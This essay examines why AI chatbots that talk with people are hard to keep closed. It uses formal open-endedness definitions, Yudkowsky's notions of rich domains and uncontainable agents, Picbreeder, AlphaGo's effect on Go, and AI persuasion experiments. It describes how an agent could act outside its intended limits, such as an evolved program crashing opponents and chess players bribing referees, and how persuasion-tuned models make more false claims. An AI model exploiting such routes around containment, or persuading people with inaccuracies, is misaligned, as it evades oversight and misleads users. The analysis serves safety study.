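# Why AI systems that converse with people are hard to keep closed

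## What makes an AI deployment closed or open-ended?

An AI deployment is a trained model used in a particular setting with particular permissions. A language model may answer visitors' questions on a library's website, where it can only write text back. The same model may run on an engineer's laptop, where it can execute code, browse the web and send email. Before releasing the model into either setting, a developer would like to know what effects it could have there. A deployment is closed if somebody can list its possible effects in advance, or at least put a firm limit on them. A pocket calculator is closed. It is much less clear whether a developer can close a chatbot, even by removing its browser and every other tool.

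A deployment can fail to be closed for two reasons. The system may be open-ended, a formally defined property that means it keeps producing new things for as long as anyone watches. It may also have more ways of acting than anyone can survey, even if it only acts once. This second property has a looser definition, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of advanced AI. Most of the misunderstanding about "closing" a chatbot starts with confusing these two properties.

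### Novelty and learnability

Open-endedness was first studied by artificial life researchers, who hoped to measure and copy the way biological evolution keeps producing new forms. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness for any kind of system. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be anything an observer is able to examine, such as scientific papers, game strategies or aircraft designs. The observer studies them in order and, after seeing the first *t*, tries to predict a later one, number *T*. A loss, ℓ(*t*, *T*), measures how far off the prediction is. The observer must choose the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, one could call any system open-ended by ignoring its artifacts and inventing better ones.

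The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions. The first is novelty:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Freeze the observer's learning at any moment and pick any later artifact. Somewhere beyond it lies another that the observer would predict even worse. The second condition is learnability:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\ \text{with}\ t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

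Here the target is fixed, and each addition to the history the observer has seen must improve the prediction. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton will find Maxwell's equations hard to anticipate and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict.

Two television sets show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. The first shows pure static. The observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and after that the set lacks novelty because every frame is exactly as unpredictable as the last. On the second set, someone with a remote control keeps switching to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch is a surprise, but the observer can't learn to predict the next channel because the old ones carry no information about it. Neither set is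 open-ended, though both are unpredictable in the everyday sense.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse finds a series of aircraft designs novel but learns nothing from them. An engineering student also finds them novel and learns a great deal, while an alien with vast aerospace knowledge may find nothing new in them. Once the observer is fixed, experiments can test whether the system is open-ended. The learnability condition is strict because it requires predictions to improve at every step, and Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which a longer history only rarely makes predictions worse.

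Whether a system is open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. A system is infinitely open-ended if the two conditions hold however long the observer watches, and finitely open-ended if they hold only up to some point in time. Hughes and colleagues' example of the finite kind is AdA, an agent that learned to solve puzzles in a simulated three-dimensional world whose physical rules changed from task to task. A person watching successive versions of AdA would have seen it keep gaining unexpected skills, but only for about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues write that novelty was starting to level off by then because the tasks were not rich enough and the agent's neural network was not large enough.

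That month is a rough figure. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) measured scores on unseen tasks rather than a human observer's surprise, and noted that gains "had slowed for all models" before training had fully converged. The simulated world allowed more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks, and the single-agent version trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion of them, but this huge space of possibilities did not guarantee endless novelty.

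Others doubt that novelty and learnability are enough. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could turn out novel and learnable behaviour for ever without getting better at anything. They work with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, and they ask how much the agent must know in order to earn a given reward ρ:

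$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ \ge\ \rho} I(\theta; A)$$

The symbol θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, *A* for the action, and *I* for the information that the action carries about those facts. So *B*<sub>ρ</sub> is the least information needed for a reward of ρ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the average of *B*<sub>ρ</sub> growing in proportion to time. Most textbook bandits are not open-ended. If the agent chooses from a finite list, *B*<sub>ρ</sub> cannot exceed the logarithm of the list's length, because picking out one item takes no more information than that. Even a bandit with an infinite list is not open-ended if the options are statistically independent, since learning about one teaches the agent nothing about the rest.

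Some experimental evidence supports the complaint about novelty. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated ecology of language models that leave artifacts for one another. Two of its experimental conditions produced more novelty than the Core condition but simpler artifacts, with complexity scores of 0.63 and 0.60 against 0.68, and the new material did not accumulate. However, the definition of Hughes and colleagues is still easier to apply to systems that hold conversations, because Zhu and Van Roy's definition requires a reward function, and nobody can write one down for a chat.

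### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

Yudkowsky asks whether people could know in advance all the strategies available to an agent. Narrow domains are small enough for that. Rich domains are too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and people don't know enough about how these domains work to rule out particular outcomes. How rich a domain is depends on who is searching it.

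Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, calls a game "logical" when we treat its rules as the laws of physics in a universe that contains only the board and two players. Logical tic-tac-toe is about as narrow as a domain gets. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and a child can learn never to lose. Tic-tac-toe played at a table against a living person is a different domain, because the opponent can be bribed and someone can move the pieces while nobody is looking.

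Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an entry on a now-archived AI alignment site, lists a dozen ways to win a real game of chess. A player could choose a move that is likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy the opponent, cause a lapse of memory, or offer to lose some future games in exchange for this one. The list also includes drugs, bribes for the referees, sabotaged cameras, and a circuit that happens to work as a radio. Nearly all of these methods work through a human being, and a player who could only make moves and talk could still try the first four.

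The entry is an unfinished draft and argues mainly by example. It supports its general claim by pointing out that real things are connected to other real things, which proves little on its own. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, but as the entry concedes, no agent seems able to use that pull. A domain becomes rich through connections that an agent can exploit. People are such connections, which is why they matter so much to the argument about chatbots.

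In a rich domain, an overseer may face an agent that is cognitively uncontainable. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) applies this term to an agent when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or sharply predict what it can and cannot do. Containability depends on the domain. A novice cannot contain a strong chess program on the board, but can contain it in the wider world, knowing that it will not reach out and upset the pieces. A person who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe will always draw against a perfect player, so even a superior opponent is containable there, provided that it really has no moves outside the game. Yudkowsky adds a strong form, in which the agent relies on facts we lack, so we would not recognise its plan as a good one even if we saw it. For example, an eleventh-century householder shown a sketch of an air conditioner, without an explanation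 or demonstration, would not see that it could cool his house.

An agent may be uncontainable without being cleverer than its overseers if it searches in places where they would not have looked. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts a 1997 student contest at the University of Texas at Austin in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unbounded board. One entry, produced by simulated evolution, won many games by opening with moves extremely far from the centre. Its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. The moves won because the game ran on actual computers, and the rules of tic-tac-toe alone would have given them no such effect. The story is one of 32 in the paper, all picked for being surprising, so it doesn't indicate how often such things happen, but it does show that a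 game that looks narrow can leave an agent many more options than its rules describe.

### Endless novelty is not the main worry

A system can be open-ended and harmless. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as open-ended. During training it kept finding strategies that were new to expert players. The experts could learn from these strategies, and AlphaGo then found others that beat the experts again, but all it produced was moves in a board game. Their even milder example is a person reading Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty, who will find the series both novel and learnable until they reach the limits of their memory.

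Conversely, a single finished object can be impossible to bound in advance. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment in which the engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to rewire a reconfigurable chip until it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, it did so perfectly. Thompson then disabled the parts with no connection to the working circuit, expecting no effect, but performance fell. The circuit apparently relied on subtle electromagnetic coupling between components and on quirks of that particular chip, and it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. It did one thing and would not have kept producing new inventions, but no designer would have listed the way it worked among the possibilities.

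Safety arguments mostly need the second property. A developer who calls a deployment closed is claiming that certain harms cannot happen, or cannot exceed some limit, and one unforeseen strategy is enough to defeat that claim, whether or not others follow. Under the formal definition, a system whose products people can no longer understand or learn from fails the learnability condition, so it is no longer open-ended for human observers. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that such a system may be unsafe. A test for open-endedness would therefore come back negative in one of the cases that should worry an overseer most.

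Open-endedness still affects safety, though in a more limited way. When a system keeps changing, a list of its possible effects goes out of date, and a limit on those effects that held at release may not hold a year later. A developer who wants a closed deployment therefore has a reason to cut off the system's sources of novelty as well as its means of acting.

### What a developer can withhold

Today's language models are, on the face of it, good candidates for closing. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer able to model that dataset, for the same reason as the first television. They attach two qualifications. Developers retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own exchanges with people, and a model's output depends on the text in front of it, which can combine old ideas in new ways. What the developer can take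 away follows fairly directly from this:

- Internet access, which offers an ever-growing environment and a route to outside systems.
- Tools, such as a code interpreter or a connection to someone's files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives an idea of how much there may be to remove: a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to services like Google Drive.
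- Memory, so that nothing carries over from one conversation to the next.
- Other agents. Where several learn side by side, the best strategy for each keeps shifting as the others adapt.
- Further training, so that the model's weights stay as they were at release.

Commercial products already do part of this. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, turns off agent mode and deep research, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. The setting is meant to keep private data from leaking through prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads. This is a narrower goal than containment. The setting does not change memory, file uploads or the possible use of conversations for training, and OpenAI cautions that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still distort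 an answer.

A stricter developer could withhold everything on the list by giving the system no web access, tools, memory or contact with other agents, and by freezing its weights. A person would still read its answers in the chat window, remember them the next day and be able to act on them. In Lockdown Mode, a user with a personal account can also switch the protection off for a single chat, from a label in the message box.

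## Why would talking to people keep a deployment open-ended?

The strictest deployment described above is a frozen model that can only exchange text with a person. The argument that even this deployment is not closed runs as follows:

1. People send the model messages that nobody listed in advance.
2. The model's answers can change what people believe.
3. People who act on an answer can do anything that people can do, including things the developer has prevented the model from doing itself.
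4. People pass answers on to others who never used the model.
5. So a limit on the model's own actions does not limit the effects of the deployment.

The argument applies even to a model that has no goals and answers every question honestly, although a model trying to get round its restrictions would be more worrying.

### How well the premises hold up

Any chat window that accepts free text will receive messages that nobody listed in advance. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> strings of twenty words, though most are nonsense. As AdA's vast range of tasks showed, a large number of possibilities is little evidence of open-endedness, which depends on whether people keep bringing the model material that leads it to do something new.

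One place to check this is Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post. A human user sets up each agent, chooses its instructions and source material, and can revise them later. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments from the first half of 2026 and studied the 30,076 agents that posted regularly. They turned each post into a vector representing its meaning, then measured how far apart each agent's posts were within a week. On this scale, two unrelated Reddit posts by different people are about 0.89 apart. Posts by the same Reddit user averaged 0.79 apart, and posts by the same agent averaged 0.49. The agents' average fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks.

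About one agent in eight ranked in the top fifth both for how varied its posts were and for how much they differed from other agents' posts. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 users and surveyed 53. Users of the more varied agents tended to supply broad material and to change it when the output became repetitive. One had set up his agent to discuss food affordability, noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff", and widened its subject to finance. In the survey, 69% of users with more varied agents listed originality among the qualities they judged by, compared with 39% of the rest.

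This evidence is suggestive at best. The survey difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and users weren't assigned to agents at random, so they may not have caused the difference. Every agent on Moltbook also had a human behind it, yet about two thirds of the agents observed for at least four weeks became less varied. People can supply material that nobody listed, but many don't. When they do, it seems to have a large effect. *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that when people and a model took turns writing a story, the people introduced more of the new ideas, and their surprising turns influenced what followed more than the model's did.

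The weak form of the premise about beliefs, that a model's answers can change what people believe and do, is easy to defend. Someone who asks a library's chatbot when the building opens, and then arrives at ten instead of nine, has changed both a belief and an action. The strong form is that a model can persuade people of views they would otherwise have rejected, which has to be tested by experiments on persuasion. The argument requires only the weak form, but how much anyone should worry about its conclusion depends on whether the strong form is true.

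Withholding tools does little to limit the actions a model can bring about, because users can act on what it writes. A model without a code interpreter can still write a program for the user to run, and one without an email account can draft a letter for the user to send. Unlike a code interpreter, users exercise judgement. They may refuse, misunderstand or lose interest, which stops many bad ideas. But the developer did not design this safeguard and cannot inspect it, and its quality varies from one user to the next.

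People can pass a model's answers on, so the answers can affect others who never talk to the model. A teacher may put an answer into a lesson, or a programmer may paste one into software that thousands of strangers use. Even a developer who personally knew everyone who talks to the model would not know everyone its answers affect.

It follows from the premises that a developer shouldn't infer a deployment's effects from a list of the model's permitted actions. This doesn't mean the effects will be large, harmful or endlessly new, and a developer could still try to establish limits on them in another way, for example by showing that people rarely act on answers of a certain kind.

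### A frozen model, alone and with its users

Hughes and colleagues argue that a frozen model is not open-ended on its own, because an observer who has learned the patterns in its training data will find only chance variation in its output. A human reader may not notice this, because the data are so broad that they forget earlier material before reaching the end.

Some notation shows what changes when people join in. Write *q*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) for the share of messages at time *t* that consist of the text *x*, and *p*(*y* | *x*) for the chance that the frozen model answers *x* with *y*. The mix of answers that the deployment produces is then

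$$P_t(y) = \sum_x p(y \mid x)\, q_t(x)$$

Freezing a model's weights fixes how likely it is to give each answer to a given question. If the mix of questions also stayed the same, the mix of answers would never change, and an observer who had learned it would find later answers no harder to predict. But people read the answers, learn from them and ask something else, so the mix of questions drifts and the mix of answers drifts with it. An observer who knew the model perfectly could forecast its answer to any given question, but would still not know what people were going to ask next.

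Open-endedness requires learnability as well as a drifting *q*. If people changed the subject at random, the deployment would be no more learnable than the television with the remote control. But people's questions tend to build on one another, so earlier conversations help predict later ones. A model and its users together are therefore plausibly open-ended, though nobody has tested this with the formal definition.

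People can keep a deployment open-ended in three ways. First, they supply text that can lead the model to recombine old ideas. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this could be open-ended if something outside the model checks which combinations are good. In a chat, the user can check them by running the code or pointing out a gap in a proof. Second, their conversations may become training data for the next release, even if the current model's weights are frozen. Third, people can select one answer out of ten and start the next conversation from it, and no setting on the model's side prevents that.

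Some evidence suggests that models' output goes stale without outside input. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model's output becomes its next input, with nobody prompting it. Changing the subject periodically made the text more surprising and better connected, as judged mainly by other language models. Presumably a timer could do this as well as a person. An experiment by Shiiku and colleagues, which Lai and colleagues summarise, compared AI-only networks with networks of AI systems and people, using 879 human participants. The AI-only networks started out creative but lost diversity with each round, while the mixed networks stayed creative and ended up the most diverse.

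Putting two creative parties together doesn't guarantee open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues warn that two systems that are each open-ended alone could interact so badly that neither remains so. They also warn that combining people and AI could cause unforeseen problems even if each part were safe on its own.

### Picbreeder: the users do the choosing

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing the brightness and colour of each point from its coordinates. The user picked the pictures they liked from a set, and the program made a new set by randomly altering or crossing the networks behind them. Once satisfied, the user published a picture, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. The program had no target picture and no measure of quality.

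The Picbreeder site opened in August 2007. Three years later, it had over 7,500 published pictures, which users had made through more than 155,000 selections (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). The pictures included faces, animals and landscapes, and they looked markedly different from those that random networks of similar complexity produce. Of the published pictures, 88.1% descended from an earlier one, by the same user or someone else. Each active registered user influenced 2.3 others on average in this way, but at least half influenced nobody. If a chatbot's answers spread as unevenly, the typical answer will not be passed on, and a few will reach many people.

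Picbreeder resembles a frozen chatbot in that its rule for altering networks stayed the same, while the results kept changing because people kept choosing among the pictures. The website stored every published picture, whereas a chatbot without memory stores nothing, but users can reduce this difference by saving an answer and pasting it into a new conversation.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are necessary by rebuilding Picbreeder and replacing its users with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images. The researchers ran each setting six times, with 2,000 sessions per run. In some runs, they gave the model up to 1,000 different personalities, one per session. They then scored how closely the pictures came to depicting 1,824 common objects (recall) and how widely the pictures and their captions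 spread out (visual and semantic coverage). Higher scores are better on all three measures.

| Who chose the pictures | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model, one personality | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The version with 1,000 personalities comes close to the human archive and narrowly beats it on semantic coverage. However, Earle and colleagues report that 10–20% of the pictures in the runs with many personalities were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret, which may well inflate the score. Random choice also scores suspiciously well, so the measures probably miss much of what people see in the pictures. To the eye, the human archive is more varied and more refined. One line of descent in it runs from a face to an eye to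 a frog to a car, while a comparable line from the model runs from a bird to a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), shows a run with a longer memory in which every picture on the top-rated list is a soda can lid with the maximum rating of 5.

People are probably not the only possible source of novelty. A developer who replaced a chatbot's users with a thousand varied AI agents might recover much of it. Closing a deployment therefore means removing other agents as well as people. If only the agents are removed, people are the remaining source of novelty.

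### What AlphaGo changed

AlphaGo could do far less than a chatbot. On its turn it could place a stone on one of at most 361 points, pass or resign. Those options were easy to list, but nobody in 2016 could have predicted what human professionals would go on to play.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves from games between professionals, played from 1950 to 2021. They graded the moves with KataGo, a later Go program that plays better than any human. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move (*W*<sub>AI</sub>) and after the human's (*W*<sub>human</sub>). The Decision Quality Index is

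$$\text{DQI} = 100\% - (W_{\text{AI}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

A player scores 97 for a move that leaves a 52% chance of winning when the best move would have left 55%. Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game at which the sequence of moves no longer matched any earlier game in the record. They looked only at the first 60 moves, so they subtracted the number of that move from 60. A game that leaves the record at move 10 scores 50, and one that leaves it at move 20 scores 40.

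The quality of professional Go play was comparatively flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs came out the following year. Novelty jumped at the same time, although its index normally drifts down as more games are recorded. Before AlphaGo, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than a familiar one, after adjusting for player and stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, which almost closed the gap.

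Memorising the programs' moves may explain some of the professionals' improvement, but it cannot explain all of it. Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have reached a position not in the record by move 21, and a player can hardly have memorised an answer to a position that has never occurred. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record, dating them just before AlphaGo's victory, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

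The study has no comparison group of professionals who had never heard of AlphaGo, so the evidence for causation is mainly timing. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty produced the better play or merely accompanied it. Hughes and colleagues cite the study to claim that people can improve their win rate against AlphaGo by learning from it. The data don't show this, because all the games were between humans.

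Even so, this is the best documented case of a system with a short, complete list of outputs changing what people do in ways that nobody had listed. But the change stayed within Go. Shin and colleagues measured only Go moves, and players probably learned little from the placement of stones that would be useful elsewhere. Lee himself concluded that he "must study Go more". Someone could have predicted in 2016 that AlphaGo would mostly influence how people play Go, and this would have been a useful limit even though the individual moves were unforeseeable. Nobody can make a similar prediction about a chatbot that will discuss medicine, chemistry and its user's marriage.

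### Books have readers too

A cookbook also changes its readers' beliefs, and they can act on it and lend it to friends. A search engine even accepts queries that nobody listed in advance. If a chatbot is not closed for these reasons, then a public library doesn't seem to be closed either, and few people worry about public libraries.

Much of this objection is right. A library is not closed in the sense used here, and for many questions a chatbot adds very little to it. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg will get the same answer from either. The Go case also gives the objection some support, because professionals could study records of AlphaGo's games much as they would study a book, and we cannot tell from Shin and colleagues' data which players did this and which practised with a program.

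A model writes its answer after reading the question, so nobody has read the answer before it reaches the user. A librarian, by contrast, can read a book before shelving it, and every borrower gets the same text. If the user objects to the model's answer, the next one can take the objection into account. A traditional search engine also responds to the user, but with pages that other people wrote for other purposes. It is more open than a frozen model in one respect, because the web it searches keeps growing, but it doesn't write an argument for a particular reader and revise it when the argument fails.

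On the Picbreeder website, each visitor's choices determined which pictures appeared next. If the 7,500 pictures had hung in a gallery instead, visitors could have admired them, talked about them and perhaps gone home to paint, but their reactions would not have changed what was on display. How much this kind of responsiveness adds to a chatbot's influence is an empirical question, and the answer may vary widely by subject.

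### Is the thesis trivial?

Human society was producing new ideas long before chatbots existed. A critic could therefore say that any system that includes people is open-ended, including a pencil and its users, and that we learn nothing about AI from the thesis.

A model should be credited only with the effects that would not have happened without it, not with everything its users do, and these effects can be hard to identify. Go offers a long baseline for comparison. Professionals invented moves throughout the 66 years before AlphaGo, yet the quality of their play changed little compared with what followed. The record therefore gives some empirical evidence that a machine that could only place stones altered the course of a human activity that was already open-ended.

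Chatbots may also make their users less inventive rather than more. Lai and colleagues cite a brainstorming study by Meincke and colleagues in which 94% of the toy designs people produced with AI help overlapped in concept, compared with none of the designs people produced unaided. This weakens any claim that conversation must lead to endless novelty, but it is much less help to a developer who wants to limit harm, because a million people adopting the same bad idea could still be harmful.

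The thesis is also worth stating because it is easy to infer that a model with no tools can't do anything. Anyone who already rejects that inference will find the thesis obvious.

### People have limits

People get tired, forget things and can't carry out every plan described to them. Perhaps a deployment that acts only through people inherits these limits, in which case its effects are bounded after all.

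People do have limits in that sense, but very loose ones. A single Picbreeder user bred a published picture for about 20 generations on average before stopping. Because each user could start where another had left off, the average picture had 151 generations behind it. Of the 763 top-rated pictures, only about 2% had a total ancestry of 20 generations or fewer. The point at which individuals tired was therefore a poor guide to what the group could reach. Likewise, the limits on a chatbot's users are those of people working together with all their tools and institutions, so a safety case offers little assurance if it only rules out outcomes worse than organised people can cause.

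Human limits still matter in practice, because what a system produces depends greatly on who its users are and how many it has. Picbreeder had received almost 90,000 visits when Secretan and colleagues wrote about it, but they report that most visitors showed little interest in breeding anything. The ten most prolific users, about 2% of those registered, published over half of the top-rated pictures.

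### Removing the human source and reducing it

The argument supports the claim that a developer cannot remove the human source of openness from a deployment that talks to people. As long as somebody reads the answers and is free to act on them, some effects will remain that nobody listed. The argument does not support the claim that a developer cannot reduce that source, though people who find it persuasive sometimes draw that conclusion too.

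A made-up example shows how much can depend on the difference. Suppose that one conversation in a million leads somebody to do a kind of harm that the developer had not foreseen, and that conversations are independent of one another. The chance of at least one such harm in *n* conversations is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n$$

If each conversation independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm would be about 0.1% over a thousand conversations and above 99.99% over ten million. The developer has removed nothing in either case, yet most people would readily accept the small deployment and think hard about the large one. Real conversations are not independent, because a phrase that misleads one reader may mislead many, so the harms could come in clusters.

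A developer could reduce the number of conversations, the chance that any one of them goes wrong, or the range of things an answer can convey. Arbital's entry on rich domains mentions an extreme version of the third approach, restricting a question-answering AI's options so drastically that its domain becomes narrow. The entry calls this a central difficulty for that line of research, partly because developers would also need to know that they had succeeded.

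## How far can conversation with an AI change what people think and do?

Researchers have run large randomised experiments to test whether a chatbot can talk people out of political views they already hold, or into doing something they had not planned to do. In most of them, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, chat by text with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rate the statement again. A control group has a conversation about something else, or none at all. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end.

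### The AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the hardest test so far of AI models against human persuaders. The four experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting data, and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three measured opinions and the last measured donations to charity.

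The human persuaders included 132 ordinary members of Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies, and 87 people who had come through a four-round online persuasion tournament. The others were 56 elite debaters from world championship competition and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Depending on their group, the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise on live participants, and they competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the opinion experiments, all six had instructions to persuade by providing information.

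Participants in the opinion experiments each discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a person or a model, and weren't told which. Conversations ran for two to ten turns and typically took 14 minutes. The researchers measured opinion before and after as the average of three ratings from 0 to 100. The control group instead chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so the comparison separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of talking to a machine.

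In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, the AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group. That is enough to move someone from 40, mildly against a policy, to 54, barely in favour. The AI moved opinion 6.0 points more than the elite debaters did, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers, who moved it 6.9 points relative to the control group. No individual human persuader did better than the AI, and the AI led in 45 of the 49 participant subgroups the researchers examined.

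In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. The AI's lead over these conversations was also 6.0 points, which suggests that the humans didn't do badly just because they tried to beat a machine at reciting facts. The rules put the humans at some disadvantage, because nobody could paste text and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of their messages, but a real campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster.

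### Slowing the AI down

In these experiments, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this difference explained the AI's lead by changing the setup for both the AI and the debaters.

They gave debaters a coaching tool with which to practise against the AI that had beaten them, go over their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Then they slowed the AI down. Delaying its messages was easy, but keeping them short was harder because models follow word limits loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target length every day:

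$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here *Ē* is the debaters' average message length, *M̄*<sub>t</sub> is the model's average up to day *t*, and *p*<sub>t</sub> is the share of the planned conversations completed. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Long early messages lead to shorter later ones, and the overall average ends up close to the debaters'.

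| Persuader | Words per message | Delay in seconds | Effect relative to the full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

Limiting the AI to human length and speed eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, since both fell short of the full-speed AI by almost exactly the same amount. The slowed AI still changed minds as effectively as elite debaters who had trained specifically to beat it. Subtracting 4.2 points from the average effect of 13.9 leaves nearly 10, so the restriction removed roughly 30% of the AI's influence. A developer could reduce a chatbot's influence by capping the length and speed of its replies, but every user would get shorter and slower answers, including those who only wanted help with a spreadsheet. The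 cap also wouldn't limit the number of conversations, and a chatbot can hold far more of them at once than a debater can.

The researchers think this is because speed lets the AI fit more factual claims into a conversation. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI nearly 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for the strength of its arguments and for how much they felt they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

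That last figure comes from only 13 averages, and the experiment changed message length and delay together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. We also don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Accuracy seems to matter little. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

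### More facts, and more false ones

An earlier study also led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had already suggested that the number of claims a model makes affects how persuasive it is. The study examined what makes one model more persuasive than another, using three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, carried it out with several universities, and *Science* later published it.

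Larger models were slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adds about 1.6 points of persuasion. Training after that initial stage can add more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. To make models more persuasive, the researchers also trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o, which needs a data centre.

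The instructions mattered too. Telling a model to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Personalisation, which has worried people since the Cambridge Analytica affair, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

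More persuasion tended to come with less accuracy. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, mostly with another model, 81% were more accurate than not. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model producing many claims may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker ones.

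Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion, combining the most effective models, instructions and training methods, would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. A developer could make most of these changes without giving the model any new tools or permissions.

### Smaller effects and null results

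Other experiments have found smaller effects. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos in two experiments on more than 10,000 people. In one, participants either watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, or talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the same policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. The other compared a newer Claude model with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, which did slightly better on one of the two measures.

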